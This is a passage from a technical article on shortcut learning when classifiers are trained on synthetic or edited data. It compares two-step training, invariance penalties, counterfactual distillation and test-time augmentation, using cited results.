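The two-step method is clearly better, but the trace may not be the reason. Additive balancing does badly partly because the original cue still predicts the label in the combined data. The researchers also blurred, pixelated and added noise to the synthetic faces, which should make them easier to recognise as synthetic. Uniform and additive balancing each lost about 7 points, and the two-step method lost almost 6. Perhaps the networks already recognised the synthetic faces so well that a stronger trace made no difference.

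Better generators probably won't solve the problem soon. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions, and a classifier still separated the copies from the originals with very high confidence. The paper also warns that someone who chooses a model by its score on synthetic pictures won't notice if it does badly on real ones.

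*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared mixing with separation using the same generator. The tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds despite misleading backgrounds, blond hair from other hair despite a link with gender, and men from women despite a link with age. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
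|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 63.7 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Real and balanced generated pictures together | 77.9 | 48.3 | 74.8 |
| Both together, with all groups made equal | 79.1 | 46.7 | 70.4 |
| Generated pictures first, then real ones | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |

Mixing did not help on CelebA. In the second row, the 200,000 real pictures may have outweighed the generated ones, but that can't explain the third row, where the groups were equal. A network that combined gender with the generator's trace would produce this result. The comparison is imperfect because in the last row the second step trained only the network's final layer.

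### When fine-tuning brings the bias back

The real pictures in the second step are still biased, so the network can lower its error by relearning the old cue. Qraitem and colleagues therefore add a bias-reduction method to that step, such as resampling, which draws equally from every group, or GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups the network does worst on.

These methods also work on mixed data, but each group must then be split into real and synthetic images. With two labels and two backgrounds, this gives eight groups instead of four. The researchers report that their two-step training still performed best when they added these methods to all the competing approaches, and they say the larger number of groups makes mixed training harder.

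For two-way pairs, resampling over eight groups is still worth trying. The groups are the combinations of label, background and whether the picture was edited. In the cow example, where the background matched the label in 90% of the originals, four groups contain 450 pictures each and four contain 50 each. If the builder draws equally from each group, no rule based on background and trace does better than chance. But 200 of the 2,000 pictures then supply half the training examples, and a network may memorise them. With one-way editing, the groups of edited pictures with cows are empty, and resampling can't fill them.

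The learning rates listed by Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the second step sometimes did very little. The lowest is 10⁻⁹ for the two-step method and 10⁻⁷ for the methods it was compared with. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so even thousands of updates at 10⁻⁹ would barely change the weights. These rates are presumably for the second step, since the network would learn nothing from a first step at 10⁻⁹. The researchers chose the rates using validation data with at least ten pictures from every group, and anyone applying the method would need such data too.

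Basu and colleagues ran From Fake to Real on data with 99.9% bias. The method helped on two of the three datasets, but on CelebA its worst-group accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 31.7% for training on real images alone. To address this, they freeze every layer except the last in the second step. With images from an ordinary image generator, this version scored 77.1% on CelebA.

Freezing may explain only part of their version's advantage, since they also changed the prompts, the selection of pictures and the training objective. They measured accuracy after each step at the datasets' ordinary bias levels. Training the whole network on real pictures raised From Fake to Real's accuracy from 45.3% to 69.5% on Waterbirds and from 48.9% to 68.9% on CelebA. Their version had already reached 65.4% and 78.3% before it was trained on any real pictures, so most of its advantage at these bias levels came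 from the first step.

### Using two steps with edited pairs

All these experiments used fully generated images. Someone with edited pairs might train first on the edited copies and then on the originals, but the copies are rarely balanced. With one-way editing, they all have the same label, so the model can't learn to tell the classes apart from them. With two-way editing, 90% of the copies on grass have no cow, so the first step would teach the model to associate grass with the absence of a cow, the reverse of the original background rule.

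Qraitem and colleagues found that pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real data made the results much worse. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) similarly reports that disease classifiers pretrained on images matching the biased real distribution did worse every time than those trained on the real images alone. Pretraining on images balanced across demographic groups did better than training on the real images alone, however much real data the second step used.

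The builder therefore needs either label-preserving copies alongside the flipped ones for the first step, or equal numbers from each combination of label and background. The second option leaves 200 of the 1,000 copies. Separation also doesn't help if insertion and removal leave different marks, because those marks predict the label within the first step.

### Penalising features that reveal the edit

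Another approach is to train on edited and unedited examples together but penalise the network for representing whether an example was edited. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the standard method. Shared layers turn each input into features. One classifier uses the features to predict the label, and a second uses them to predict the source, which here would be "edited" or "unedited". The second classifier learns to predict the source accurately, while the shared layers learn to produce features that make it fail. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) uses this as part of a larger method for training with synthetic images.

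With one-way editing, the penalty removes information about the concept along with information about the edit. Suppose every unedited picture has a cow and no edited one does. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the classifier must predict "cow" for the same share *q* of pictures in each. It is then wrong on 1 − *q* of the unedited pictures and *q* of the edited ones, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

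More generally, let *a* be the share of unedited examples with the label and *b* the share of edited examples with it. The error rates are at least |*a* − *q*| and |*b* − *q*|, so their sum is at least |*a* − *b*|. In the sexism data described earlier, two-thirds of the unedited posts were sexist and none of the edited ones were, so the sum would be at least 67%. A classifier that got every unedited post right would have to call two-thirds of the edited ones sexist.

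*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind, which also covers features that are only partly aligned. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that better alignment increases the combined error when the label proportions differ. The remedy suggested by its title is to match the groups within each label. A builder would then compare edited pictures without cows only with natural pictures without cows. This requires natural examples of the label, and it hides any other differences between the two groups, even ones that matter. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also warns that requiring invariance is too strict and can discard information about the label.

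With two-way editing, half of each group has a cow, so the bound is zero and the penalty needn't reduce accuracy, but it may not help either. The combined rule gives 500 "cow" answers among the 1,000 unedited pictures and 500 among the 1,000 edited ones, and it is right 90% of the time in both groups. If the network computes the rule's answer in its early layers and passes on only that answer, the second classifier has nothing to detect, even if it compares the groups within each label. Attaching the penalty to earlier layers might prevent this, but these papers contain no test with counterfactual pairs.

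A different penalty limits which pixels can affect the answer. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, edited the backgrounds of training pictures and kept their labels. They then added this term to the training loss:

*L* = ‖(1 − *M*) ⊙ ∇*f*‖².

Here *M* is 1 for unedited pixels and 0 for edited ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ∇*f* measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for the correct label. The penalty term is large when the network's answer depends on the edited region. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 62.2% without edited images, 71.4% with them, and 80.7% with both edited images and the penalty. The gains on two other datasets were under one percentage point. Waterbirds tests reliance on backgrounds, so the network may have learned to ignore backgrounds in general rather than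 editing traces.

For pairs in which the edit changes the label, this penalty would train the network to ignore the cow. The builder would have to reverse the mask and penalise reliance on anything outside the edited region. In principle, that would keep the network from using the background or the decoder's marks there, and therefore from using the combined rule. It wouldn't affect traces inside the region, and Nagano and colleagues didn't try it.

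### Letting a teacher label the edits

Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes new edits aimed at the classifier's own mistakes. It is the method from *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, mentioned earlier, in which a teacher checks each edit that changes the student classifier's answer. One of the tasks is to recognise smiling in photographs where a copyright tag goes with smiles. A round works like this:

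1. The program takes a training photograph of, say, a smiling person and sets "not smiling" as the target.
2. An image generator alters the photograph until the student gives the target answer.
3. The teacher compares the two versions and decides whether the expression has changed.
4. If it has, the edited picture gets the new label. If only the tag has changed, the picture keeps the label "smiling".
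5. The student trains again with the edited pictures added.

According to the written description, the method adds both kinds of picture to the training data, but the printed algorithm adds only those that keep their old label. To decide which round produced the best student, the researchers edit validation pictures and measure the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes. Ordinary validation accuracy would be misleading if the validation pictures had the same bias as the training data.

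The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and misleading cue. Every task except the follicle task used 1,000 pictures and a correlation of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. DFR retrains the final layer on balanced data, and RR-ClArC penalises reliance on a known misleading feature.

| Task | Original student | GroupDRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
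| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, with copyright tag | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, linked to gender | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells, linked to hospital | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles, linked to size | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Distillation performed best on four of the five tasks, although the competing methods were given each picture's group. It also worked when the cue matched the label in every training picture, which leaves DFR and RR-ClArC with no counterexamples to learn from. In the follicle task, which comes from real toxicity testing, size alone would classify 82% of the pictures correctly, but the biological difference lies in the surrounding layers of cells.

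The teacher's knowledge accounts for much of the gain. With a teacher that answered at random, the student did no better than guessing, and random changes made with the same kind of generator improved results on only the first two tasks. In most experiments the teacher was again a model trained without the misleading correlation, but a human teacher also improved the student on the squares. The choice of generator also mattered. Edits made with DiME lowered accuracy on the cancer task from 55.3% to 48.4%.

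The first round can create the combined rule. If a cow classifier relies on grass, the generator will swap the grass for sand and leave the cow, and the teacher will keep the old label. Most cows in the edited pictures are then on sand and most empty scenes are on grass, the same counts as in the flipped copies in the two-way example.

Unlike a fixed set of pairs, though, this procedure can correct the problem in the next round. A student that has learned the combined rule changes its answer when a picture passes through the generator, even if the cow and grass remain intact. The teacher still detects the cow and keeps the label, so the training set gains the label-preserving copies it lacked. The researchers didn't examine this, but their students' accuracy shows that the students hadn't simply adopted the combined rule, which would score 50% on balanced natural pictures.

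### Averaging over edited versions of a test input

Counterfactual test-time augmentation leaves the classifier alone. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* applies it to classifiers that use a known shortcut, such as gender when judging from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal. An editor makes a version of each test biography for each gender, the classifier judges both, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

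*f*(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ(*x*) *M*(*x*ₛ),

where *x*ₛ is the version with shortcut value *s*, *M* is the classifier's probability and the weights add up to 1.

The researchers prove that the best weight for each value is its probability in the training data given the relevant content, which here is everything about the person's work. Suppose 95% of attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of paralegals are women, and the content of a biography makes it 80% likely that the person is a paralegal. An ideal classifier trained on these data would assign a 99% probability of paralegal to the female version and 17% to the male one. Among people whose biographies have such content, 77% are women (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and weighting the two predictions by 0.77 and 0.23 gives the correct 80%, while equal weights give 58%.

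Equal weights still put the biographies in the right order, because under the paper's assumptions the average always rises with the correct probability. The best weights depend on the training data, which the user may not have. If the classifier is a language model, the user can estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to the text of each version. This works only if those probabilities reflect the training data and the editor's versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. An automatic procedure looks for signs that these conditions fail and uses equal weights if it finds any.

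The researchers trained six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on the biographies and on a second task, grading mathematics solutions that came with a user's opinion. They reversed the link between shortcut and label in the test data. The table gives AUCs, first for models trained to predict all the text and then for models trained to predict only the label.

| Method | Mathematics, all text | Occupation, all text | Mathematics, label only | Occupation, label only |
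|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Automatic choice | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data, no edits | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

On occupation, the automatic choice did about as well as training on balanced data. On mathematics with label-only training, it improved the order of the solutions, but many of their probabilities were still on the wrong side of the threshold. It therefore classified only 52% of solutions correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 72% for balanced training.

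### How test-time edits bring in the trace

In the mathematics task, a program swaps one fixed sentence for another and changes nothing else. For the biographies, Claude Opus writes the edits. If its versions for one gender are more fluent, the language model will assign them higher probability and give them too much weight. One of the automatic checks tests for weights that nearly always favour the same value, but it could miss a smaller bias.

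Averaging predictions over edited versions of a test picture has a more serious problem when the classifier was trained on edited pairs. Averaging removes only the effect of what differs between the versions, and they may all carry the trace. Suppose a cow classifier was trained on pairs in which the editor only removed cows, and it learned that edited pictures have no cow. If the editor then makes one version of each test picture with grass and another with sand, the classifier will predict "no cow" for both, even when the picture shows a cow.

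A classifier that uses the combined rule would predict "no cow" for edited grass and "cow" for edited sand, so its average prediction across the two edited versions would be 50% for every picture. Including the original as one of the versions doesn't help, because a natural picture with grass and its edited version with sand both get "cow", and the average reproduces the background rule. The biography experiments don't test for this, because the researchers edited equal numbers of biographies for the two occupations in both training and testing.

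The paper's equations also suggest a correction that needs no test-time edits. If the trace and the relevant content are independent within each label, the absence of the trace shifts the log-odds of every natural input by the same amount:

*λ* = log [*P*(unedited | positive) / *P*(unedited | negative)].

In the sexism data, all the sexist posts and half of the others were unedited, so *λ* is log 2. An ideal classifier would double the odds that a natural post is sexist, so a post with a true probability of 40% would get 57%. Halving the odds would undo this. The assumption is doubtful for edited pairs, because a post edited to remove sexism still resembles the sexist original. The correction is also impossible if every negative example is edited, because *λ* is then infinite.

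### What each method needs

| Method | Record of which examples are edited | Data | Teacher | Access at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step training | Needed | Balanced edited examples, real examples and a validation set covering every group | None | None |
| Invariance penalty | Needed | Edited and unedited examples of each label | None | None |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Not needed | Real examples and an image generator | A person or reliable model to judge each edit | None |
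| Counterfactual test-time augmentation | Not needed | No labelled data; unlabelled test examples for the automatic choice | None | An editor for every input, and the classifier's probabilities |
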